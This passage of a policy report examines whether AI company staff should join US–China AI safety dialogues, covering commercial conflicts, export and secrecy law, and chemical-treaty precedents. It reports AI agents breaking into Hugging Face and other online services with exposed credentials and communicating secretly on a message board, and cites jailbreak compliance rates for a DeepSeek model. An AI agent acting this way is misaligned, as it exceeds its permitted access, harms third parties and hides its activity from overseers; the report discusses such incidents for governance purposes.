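The former diplomat would know how badly the two governments have handled questions of intent. In 2015 they promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" giving their companies a commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the promise unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A technically sound explanation of why an agent entered a hospital server could meet the same distrust.

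A warning would probably come late. The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days later. Anyone warning Beijing sooner would have to speak before the developer understood what had happened, and the company researcher could advise on what is safe to say at that point. OpenAI's public account changed within a week. On 21 July it described the main model as "pre-release". By 28 July it had explained that the model was never meant for release, and disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other online services. Customers can accept such corrections, but a foreign government might suspect a cover-up. A first warning should therefore include what the company does not yet know.

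Even an accurate warning might not persuade anyone. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A warning might also go unanswered, as Kimmel recalls happening to an American call on the military hotline during the Chinese spy balloon incident of 2023. The former diplomat could suggest other offices to try. The academic has no authority to warn anyone, but a Chinese scientist who has known her for years might believe her technical explanation sooner than the company's.

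Since August 2026, a well-read academic has been able to supply much of what the company researcher knows about this incident. The company researcher would still be more useful on questions the reports leave open, such as how quickly the company could search its records today and whether the new alarms work. If the next incident involves a different developer, OpenAI's published reports will help less.

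### What chemical companies contributed to a weapons treaty

Governments have needed this kind of help from industry before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned chemical weapons and took effect in 1997, lets international inspectors visit private factories. Most weapons treaties affect only governments and their contractors. This one also affected thousands of other American companies, including makers of ballpoint pens, because some ink solvents can be used to make mustard gas, as FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* explains. The negotiators had to write inspection rules for plants their governments did not run, and the companies knew how those plants worked and what a visitor might learn from the equipment and records.

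American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons. By the 1980s they were helping to negotiate a stronger treaty, perhaps partly to repair their reputation after the damage done by Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War. At a conference of governments and companies in Canberra in 1989, the world's chemical industry fully supported a ban. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence institute, considers support from industry and civil society critical to many countries' ratification of the treaty.

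Some of the people involved were serving company staff. CSIS (2004) names Will Carpenter, who spent more than 30 years at Monsanto, as a principal representative of the American chemical industry in the negotiations and the trial inspections. He was a vice president at Monsanto in September 1991. In a letter to the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson, Carpenter (1991) wrote that "we are now committed to providing a site" for an inspection exercise with the Russians. So a company executive was arranging for a rival state's inspectors to enter an American industrial site while the treaty was still being negotiated.

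Fred Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the Senate in April 1997 that companies had helped to develop the rules for inspections and record-keeping and had tested them repeatedly, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, a summary of the hearing. He also said that they had worked hard to protect their commercial interests, especially proprietary information. The two aims were compatible, because managers could hardly support inspections that exposed their trade secrets, and a trial visit could show where that might happen.

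Not every company thought the protection was good enough. The National Center for Public Policy Research argued in *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that the trial inspections had shown how companies could lose confidential information, and that most of the firms affected did not know what the treaty would mean for them. The centre was campaigning against ratification, so it had reason to stress the dangers, but smaller business owners also complained to the Senate about the burden. According to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, the treaty would affect about 2,000 companies, while Webber's association had 193 members with more than 90% of the country's capacity for basic chemicals. Webber therefore represented only a minority of the affected companies, though they accounted for most of the production.

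Concern about trade secrets helped defeat a similar effort on biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, partly because it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). CSIS later gathered industry experts, including Carpenter, to draft plans for trial inspections, but by then there was no official negotiation for their work to inform.

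The chemical precedent supports involving company staff, but under conditions that an AI dialogue does not yet offer. In the chemical case, governments had already decided to negotiate a treaty, an association could represent the producers of most of the industry's output, and inspectors could try out draft rules at real plants. The treaty also banned weapons that the companies no longer wanted to make, whereas AI safeguards can restrict a developer's main product. Trial runs would be the easiest part to copy. Company staff from both countries could practise reporting an invented incident, using made-up logs, and find out which questions their employers could not or would not answer.

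### How much one employee can do

Carpenter was a vice president with the backing of an industry, but a researcher who attends a dialogue in a personal capacity may have little influence over her employer. She might sincerely support a longer testing period in May, only for her company to release a model in June after a week of tests. Guest and colleagues warn that other participants can lose trust in a researcher if her company's actions then contradict what she said, and they advise organisers to make the limits of each person's influence clear. They drew on earlier scientific conferences and handbooks for unofficial diplomacy, and acknowledged having limited experience of AI safety dialogues themselves.

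A company employee may also know only one part of the company's work. The OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May did not make its importance clear to the leaders who handled the security response in early July. At a dialogue in June, an OpenAI employee from another team could have honestly assured her Chinese counterparts that she knew of no such behaviour. They might have given her answer more weight than an academic's because she worked at OpenAI. It would help if participants said which systems they had worked on and what they had not seen.

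Guest and colleagues suggest that people who build AI may also be more interested in what it can do than in its dangers. They report from their own experience that some people react to warnings about powerful AI by wanting their own group to build it faster. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns people in policy as well as research. The Hugging Face incident shows how easily discussion of AI's dangers mixes with discussion of its capabilities. When OpenAI describes its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative" enough to break into other companies' systems, a listener in Beijing could take that as a reason for caution or a reason to catch up. A facilitator can steer the conversation back to safeguards, as Guest and colleagues recommend, but can't control what participants report when they get home.

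These limits affect which employee a convener should invite. A senior executive can change a company's policy but may never have heard about an alarm that went off in June. The engineer who investigated it can describe it in detail but probably can't change the policy. A convener who needs both the detail and the authority may have to invite two people from the same company.

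## Commercial interests in the room

Company staff in these dialogues work for businesses that gain from some safety rules and lose from others. Those interests can distort a conversation even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose a researcher from an American company that keeps its model weights private meets an engineer from a Chinese company that publishes its own. The researcher may suggest a session on models that anyone can download and alter, while the engineer may prefer one on the danger of a few American firms controlling the most powerful AI. Both are real safety topics, but each participant has chosen the one that threatens the other's business.

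Commercial interests also affect what participants call dangerous. In August 2026, a Chinese social media account that often signals official thinking called for a clear distinction between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition", Bloomberg reported. The distinction is hard to apply to a cheap Chinese model with weak safeguards, which is a security problem and also takes customers from Anthropic. It is also hard to apply to remedies, since checking users' identities can stop both hackers and rivals trying to copy the model.

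Participants may also be selective in what they tell their governments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites Chinese executives' worries about scarce computing power as evidence that American export controls work. Nothing suggests that those remarks came from a private dialogue. But the Chatham House Rule lets participants use what they hear without naming the speaker, so if a Chinese engineer admitted that her team was short of chips, an American company could cite the admission to argue for tighter controls.

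Company staff can be influenced by commercial interests without acting in bad faith. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic's work on preventing catastrophes had also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which business customers value. Its chief executive's warnings about AI therefore also served as marketing, though the magazine did not conclude that he was insincere. An employee whose beliefs and commercial interests support the same position may not know herself which one she is acting on.

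### Four disputes between American and Chinese companies

Export controls on chips help American developers by limiting the computing power available to their Chinese rivals. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, acknowledged a competitive purpose in an interview with the American newsletter ChinaTalk, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He did not want American hardware used in Chinese data centres to reach the frontier or "to compete with U.S. companies". He also objected on security grounds, because Chinese firms sell cloud computing to the country's armed forces and intelligence services, and he expected them to supply AI in the same way.

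Companies that sell chips have the opposite interest. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from more than 20% to about 5%, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In May 2026 Washington reportedly approved the sale of up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips to each of around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia had delivered none by late May.

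Chinese companies are divided too. Developers want more chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese chipmakers, however, benefit when Nvidia doesn't sell in China. They supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped there in 2025, according to Fudan University. Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200 to develop the domestic chip industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A DeepSeek engineer at a dialogue might therefore want chips that the Chinese government would prefer he not use.

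American developers complain that Chinese companies are using distillation to copy abilities that cost billions of dollars to develop. Anthropic describes networks of thousands of fraudulent accounts set up to do this. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

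Distillation gives Chinese developers a cheaper way to keep up, though how much of their progress depends on it is hard to say. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six or seven months behind the Americans, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Distillation must account for only part of that difference, because Chinese developers also benefit from reading American research, using efficiency methods that American companies have already proven, and obtaining leaked secrets.

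Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, so the technique itself is not in dispute. The Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* describes a new Chinese argument that a ban would be an unfair trading practice. This dispute could easily enter a safety dialogue indirectly. If an American researcher recommended the identity checks that the scientists in London proposed, her Chinese listeners could reasonably wonder whether the checks were also meant for them.

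Open-weight release divides the companies differently. Most leading Chinese developers give away their best models, which wins them users and influence but makes it hard to earn money. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium. Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Restrictions on open release would remove the Chinese developers' main advantage abroad, and American companies that charge for access would face less competition from free models.

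Anthropic's safety objection still deserves an answer. Once a company has released a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the model back. Anthropic also cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Those figures are for a 2025 model and come from an agency of one of the two rival governments, but Chinese developers could repeat the test. However, Hugging Face relied on an open Chinese model to investigate the July attack. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese developers could now sell reliability as well as low prices, since nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded.

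The newest dispute is about slowing AI development. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow AI's capability gains so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek coordination with China. Competition law would determine whether rival companies could agree on such limits. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which a Chinese company could read as an invitation to agree to stay behind.

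Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the idea, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, whereas a limit on every company lets the leaders keep their positions. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei had published a second essay by early December, and his principles for legislation included a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

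Chinese companies might gain less from an American slowdown than people in Washington fear. ChinaTalk's analysis considers a six-month delay between finishing a model and releasing it. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for new American models to learn from, so the American lead might not shrink and could even grow. American companies would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates of how much Chinese developers rely on following the Americans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent evidently disagrees with it. On 8 September he said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

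### Anthropic's positions on China and Beijing's replies

Anthropic has taken a public side in all four disputes, and has argued for chip controls since before the other three became prominent. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company's success made export controls more important. He set aside the question of whether DeepSeek threatened companies like Anthropic.

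In September 2025 the company extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by organisations based there. Even a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore with no connection to the armed forces lost access. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that no other frontier developer had done this, and that AI companies had a responsibility to put America's national security first. The ban turned away paying customers, which fits a security motive better than a commercial one, although it may also have made distillation harder.

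Anthropic published its paper on AI leadership on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. It gives three main reasons for wanting the United States to stay ahead. The Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI to repress people on a scale that human police cannot manage, and its armed forces could start using new abilities within weeks. A close race would also push companies in both countries to release models without careful testing. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, and believed these could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

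In the same paper, Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible" and expresses respect for the Chinese people and the country's AI researchers. But it thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Chinese participants are therefore being asked to cooperate with a company that considers China's weakness an advantage for the talks. Later that month, three research assistants at Fudan University placed the paper within an American debate limited to two possibilities, American dominance or China catching up, and argued that controls could also speed up China's efforts to build its own supply chain.

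The August rebuke came from Yuyuantantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. On 30 August it accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and said that substantive official talks would require the United States to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, presumably as Chinese companies. It also called for all the participants to decide together where security ends and competition begins. These are reasonable requests from a negotiating partner, whatever the tone. An American developer currently decides for itself which Chinese customers are a security threat, and it competes with some of them.

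In his essay two weeks later, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, which might have partly met the demand for audits. He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he set out four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. But he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He asked democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", partly by refusing to sell China advanced chips and cracking down on smuggling.

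Beijing's replies focused on those passages. On 13 September the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The next day Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. China Daily, another state newspaper, dismissed the proposal in an opinion piece as a "self-serving bid for profit". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published his own article on the same day as Amodei's essay. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he accused "certain countries" of using national security as an excuse to restrict technology, and listed closed-source AI as one of their methods. That criticism would apply to Anthropic, which refuses to release its models.

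Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that Chinese officials privately feared someone could turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon. Anthropic expressed a similar fear about China in its paper, warning that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Both sides object to a rival having such a tool first, and a dialogue could build on that shared concern. Anthropic's staff would find it harder to lead the discussion, because their employer decides who gets Mythos and refused the request for Chinese access in Singapore.

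The hostility has spread beyond officials. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post that he trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to provide advanced AI openly and cheaply. He particularly feared Anthropic controlling it, which he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that most Chinese commenters supported the post. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to take it down. Liu also wrote that he had to join the AI race because other companies would carry on if he stopped. His post partly resembles Amodei's essay in this respect, though Liu would entrust the technology to different people.

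Anthropic's researchers would meet people like Liu's colleagues at a technical dialogue. ChinaTalk's author found that some Chinese observers have trouble believing Amodei's stated reasons. When she told a man who works around AI that Amodei thinks democracies must lead because AI brings power, he asked whether there was really nothing else. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for the explanation in company accounts and opinion polls. An employee could correct that impression by explaining the belief in person, but a Chinese listener who decided she was sincere might not be reassured.

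Some people outside China have similar objections. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses him of overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and start an arms race. Anthropic could reply that China was pursuing AI leadership long before Amodei wrote about it. The paper notes that major Chinese chip programmes began years before the export controls.

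It is uncertain how much this has damaged Anthropic's access to Chinese counterparts. Seven months after the ban on Chinese-owned customers, its staff still attended the Singapore meeting, where a Chinese participant asked them a favour. No public report describes a Chinese institute turning them away since the rebukes. But NPR reported, in the version published by KPBS, that the September push for a slowdown was poorly received in China. A company that had said less about China would be easier to invite, even if it privately held the same views.

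### Whether these interests should disqualify company staff

The case for excluding company staff rests on their employers' financial stake. The Decoder reported that Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, and The New Indian Express puts the expected value above $2 trillion. An employee who owns shares could gain personally if Washington restricted cheap Chinese models. Such an employee may profit from misjudging a rule, a mistake that could damage a professor's reputation. The New Indian Express also cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

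Even if a company employee declares her commercial interest, the other participants still have to guess how far it has shaped her advice, and most of them know less about the technology than she does. In domestic politics, policymakers usually correct for this by hearing from companies with opposing interests. But a small dialogue might include someone from Anthropic and nobody from Nvidia or the American companies that build products on free Chinese models. Participants could then mistake the Anthropic employee's view for that of American industry. Chinese participants might also come to distrust the independent Americans beside her.

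Everyone else in the room has interests too, though these are usually smaller than those of company staff and do not all push in the same direction. Think tanks need donors, and academics need grants and sometimes hope for jobs at AI companies. A Tsinghua scientist whose laboratory is short of chips would benefit directly from looser export controls. Former officials may want to return to government, which discourages them from seeming soft on China. These interests are a good argument for asking every participant to declare theirs, but a weaker argument that company staff are no more conflicted than anyone else.

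Listeners can allow for a declared interest more easily than a hidden one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei included AI companies among the dangers of AI and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say. Everyone at a dialogue knows who pays an Anthropic researcher, but they may not know who funds a think tank's China programme. Listeners may still dismiss too much of what company staff say. China Daily's accusation of profit-seeking would not be a good reason to ignore a true warning about escaping agents. Listeners can give more weight to statements that go against the interests of the speaker's employer, such as an admission that its training encouraged agents to misbehave.

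The most practical argument for including company staff is that companies have to carry out much of what a safety agreement requires. A rule against releasing dangerous open models would require Chinese developers, who earn a fraction of what their American rivals do, to give up a major source of users. They might comply on paper and release the model through a subsidiary, unless the agreement offered them something or applied a test they considered fair. American companies respond to incentives too. Soon after Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same, which suggests that developers accept a burden more readily when a rival shares it. Academics can study such incentives from public accounts, but only someone inside a company is likely to know which obligation its executives would try to avoid.

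On balance, the conflict of interest is serious enough that company staff should not shape recommendations on chips, distillation or open release, where the rules would directly help or hurt their employers. It matters much less in discussions of how a hospital could recognise an attack by an AI agent. Slowing AI development is the hardest case, because the companies that would have to slow down would also profit from doing so on favourable terms.

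### Microsoft and Huawei's joint security guide

American and Chinese companies have cooperated in an unofficial security project before. In 2016 the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank that also convened US–China talks on cyber security, published a guide to buying secure technology. It developed the guide with Microsoft, Huawei and The Open Group, an industry standards body. Microsoft and Huawei both sold the kind of products customers would use the guide to assess. Huawei had a particular interest in persuading buyers to judge suppliers by technical evidence, because a US congressional committee had warned American companies in 2012 against buying from it.

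The project was international and produced advice for customers, so it is only a partial precedent for a dialogue between two rival states. The interests behind the guide were obvious, but anyone could read it and judge whether the questions it recommended were sensible. Outsiders cannot check a private conversation in this way. The cooperation also did not settle the political argument about Huawei, which the US government placed under severe trade restrictions in 2019.

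## What secrecy, export and foreign-policy laws let staff say

Even after an employee declares her commercial interests, the law or her contract may forbid her to answer a question. Her employer can dismiss or sue her for revealing its secrets. The US Commerce Department controls some technical knowledge much as it controls shipments of goods. Critics of private diplomacy also cite the Logan Act, a 1799 law against unauthorised dealings with foreign governments. Chinese participants face their own secrecy and technology-export laws. None of these rules bans safety dialogues, but they often prevent company staff from saying as much as the academics who take part.

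### Confidentiality and trade secrets

For most questions, the first restriction to consider is the employee's contract. Frontier developers commonly require staff to keep non-public information confidential, and that duty usually covers much more than the company's valuable secrets. An embarrassing test result may be confidential even if no rival could profit from it. This restriction is the easiest to lift because the company that enforces the contract can also permit disclosure. Attending a dialogue in a personal capacity gives an employee no right to share the company's information.

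Trade-secret law covers less information but carries heavier penalties. Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A new training method would normally qualify, while the number of false alarms from a safety monitor might not. A company can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and the Justice Department can prosecute under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for ordinary theft, or fifteen if the offender knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit.

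In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences for copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres while pursuing business ventures in China. Answering a question at a seminar is very different from taking files, but the law also covers anyone who knowingly "communicates" a secret without authorisation. Federal law protects an employee who reveals a secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not one who reveals it to a Chinese professor.

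Some staff also know government secrets. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An employer cannot authorize its staff to discuss classified work, because only the government can release that information. People with security clearances must also report foreign travel and some foreign contacts. A convener would do better to invite someone who has never worked on classified projects.

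### When a conversation counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, counts oral exchanges as releases, whether they happen in the United States or abroad. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not apply to US permanent residents or people with protected status. A Chinese-born researcher with a green card can therefore hear technical details from American colleagues that a visiting Chinese professor may not.

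"Technology" here means only information required to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. Instructions for training a model could qualify, but an account of who has the authority to stop a dangerous test probably would not, because it would not help anyone build or operate anything. Even when information qualifies, whether the speaker needs a licence depends on what the information is, where it is going and who will receive it.

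Under export law, what staff can share at these dialogues depends a great deal on who receives it. In 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply listed organisations with items the regulations cover, including technology they could send to most other Chinese organisations without one. People from both organisations have signed IDAIS statements, so an employer's lawyers would want to check who is attending a dialogue as well as what is on the agenda.

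Two exclusions, one of them for published information, take most academic science outside the regulations. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), treats unclassified technology as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a paper on a public website or presenting it at an open conference is enough. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that a conference is open if all technically qualified people are eligible to attend and participants may take notes, though organisers can limit numbers by choosing the most competent applicants. A private dialogue normally fails this test because nobody can apply. A company that wants its researcher to discuss a new result there can post the result online first.

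The other exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and which they have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national-security reasons. Companies can qualify, but they often lose the exclusion because they review papers before publication. In its guidance, BIS gives the example of a company researcher who wants to compare unpublished results on high-powered lasers with a colleague from Vietnam. She may need a licence if her employer can use its review to withhold the results. Once the company has cleared her to publish everything and she intends to do so, she can discuss the results without a licence.

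Similar research can be open to discussion at a university but restricted at a company. BIS gives the example of a university researcher who wants to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished work on advanced ceramics. It concludes that he probably needs no licence if he intends to publish, but warns him to assume that the visitor will be "debriefed later about anything of potential military value".

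Under the fundamental-research rule, when researchers leave a finding out of a paper because of security concerns, the omitted part becomes subject to the regulations. For example, a developer might publish its safety test of whether a model can help design a virus but hold back the most dangerous answers. Its staff could discuss the published part in Beijing, but they might need a licence even to describe the rest.

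### Model weights and the June 2026 suspension

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the special export classification for weights. The replacement mainly restricts chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

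No export classification now applies specifically to model weights, but general restrictions on military users and listed organisations still limit who can legally receive them. The US government can impose a new restriction very quickly, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the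 models.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, "including deemed export", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available to the public again by 1 July, and Anthropic was working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5. In Seth's (2026) *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, defended the restrictions, saying they protected American and allied infrastructure from cyberattacks.

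The order rested on an unusual reading of export law. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they received no code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The November rule narrows but keeps the old exception for remote access, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

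The controls lasted less than three weeks, but BIS can still use the same method. It sent its demand in an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that such letters do not require the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

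Dialogue participants could break an order like this without giving away any secrets. While the June controls were in force, an Anthropic employee would have needed a licence to let a Chinese professor type a question into Fable 5 on her laptop. Discussing the model's published test results would have been much safer, because the order restricted access to the models, not public information about them. A company should check for new letters just before its staff travel, and staff should give live demonstrations only if a lawyer has approved them.

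### The Logan Act

The Logan Act makes it a crime for an American citizen to deal with a foreign government or its agents without the US government's authority, if the aim is to influence that foreign government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US government measures. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Congress passed the law after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to France on his own initiative in 1798 to try to prevent a war.

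The Justice Department is responsible for enforcing the Logan Act, under which there have been only two known indictments. In 1803 a grand jury in Kentucky indicted a farmer, Francis Flournoy, for a newspaper article proposing a separate western nation allied with France. In 1852 prosecutors charged a merchant, Jonas Levy, over a letter urging Mexico's president to reject an American plan for a railway across Mexico. Neither man was convicted. In 1964 a federal judge doubted that the law was constitutional because its language was so vague.

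Most dialogues on AI safety also fall outside the law's wording. An American who explains a testing method to a Chinese professor is not negotiating with a foreign government. The law also does not apply to the many company researchers who are not American citizens. The risk is slightly greater in a Track 1.5 dialogue, where Chinese officials are present. An American employee would come much closer to what the law describes if she advised one of those officials to reject Washington's plan for reporting AI incidents because it would burden her company. Even then, a prosecution would be very unlikely.

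Staff are more likely to face political trouble than prison. Guest and colleagues warn that officials may see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy, and that participants could lose credibility at home. They advise facilitators to make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves and to avoid wider arguments about US–China relations. The request for Mythos in Singapore alarmed the White House, so an American company might also tell officials in advance that its staff are attending. This would reduce officials' suspicion, but Chinese participants might then wonder whether the staff were there on Washington's behalf.

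### Chinese secrecy and technology-export law

China's rules are less predictable for participants. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, last revised in 2024, covers science, technology and economic development as well as defence and diplomacy. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection oversees the system, and the Ministry of State Security investigates espionage. Employees with access to state secrets need approval to travel abroad. An engineer at a private developer may know no state secrets, but that is less certain if her company works for the government or the armed forces.

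Chinese officials can also classify information after someone has obtained it. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, to eight years in prison for helping his employer buy a database of Chinese oil wells. The authorities had reportedly classified the database only after the purchase. Although his case involved a commercial deal, it shows why Chinese participants might avoid sharing even mundane technical facts that no official has cleared. It should also worry Americans who ask questions in Beijing, since China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers attempts to obtain unpublished documents and data related to national security, even if they are not formally secret.

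China's Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added several uses of AI, including systems that recommend content by analysing users' data, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. These rules cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation. They might apply to an agreement to develop a safety test together, but it is less clear that they cover an informal conversation. China's Export Control Law of 2020 also applies when a Chinese citizen or company supplies controlled items, including related technical data, to a foreigner. In that respect it resembles the American rule on deemed exports.

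Chinese staff also have commercial secrets to protect. Since 2021, illegally giving trade secrets to a foreign organisation has been a separate crime under China's Criminal Law. But developers that release open-weight models have often published a lot about how they built them. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers described in *Nature* how they trained their R1 model to reason. A DeepSeek engineer may therefore be free to discuss a training method in some detail while an OpenAI researcher has to stay silent about her company's equivalent.

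### How talk about safety can make AI more powerful

Some information would be unwise to share even when nothing forbids it. Knowledge about safety overlaps with knowledge about capabilities because both explain why a model behaves as it does. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models follow human wishes. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers the raters prefer. The method also made chatbots much more useful, and therefore more profitable.

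Warning others about the teamwork training that OpenAI blames for its agents' secret communication raises the same problem. A Chinese developer might want to know exactly what that training rewarded so that it could avoid the mistake. But it could also use those details to train agents that cooperate better, and a more useful warning may reveal more of them.

Guest and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, identified three harms from the spread of AI capabilities. Companies that fear losing their methods may refuse to let staff attend. New knowledge may also speed up progress at the frontier, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems. And if more organisations can build very powerful AI, safety agreements become harder to reach and one of the developers is more likely to be reckless or malicious. They acknowledge that some people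 want knowledge to spread because they worry about a few companies holding too much power. Many Chinese participants presumably share this view.

They propose rules against sharing technical details that would speed up capabilities, invitations only for people likely to follow those rules, and discussions that focus on concepts. Organisers could also leave out researchers directly trying to make models more powerful. A dialogue would lose little by this, because an engineer who tests models or investigates incidents usually knows more about safety failures than someone who designs training methods. Such an engineer also usually knows fewer of the company's most valuable secrets.

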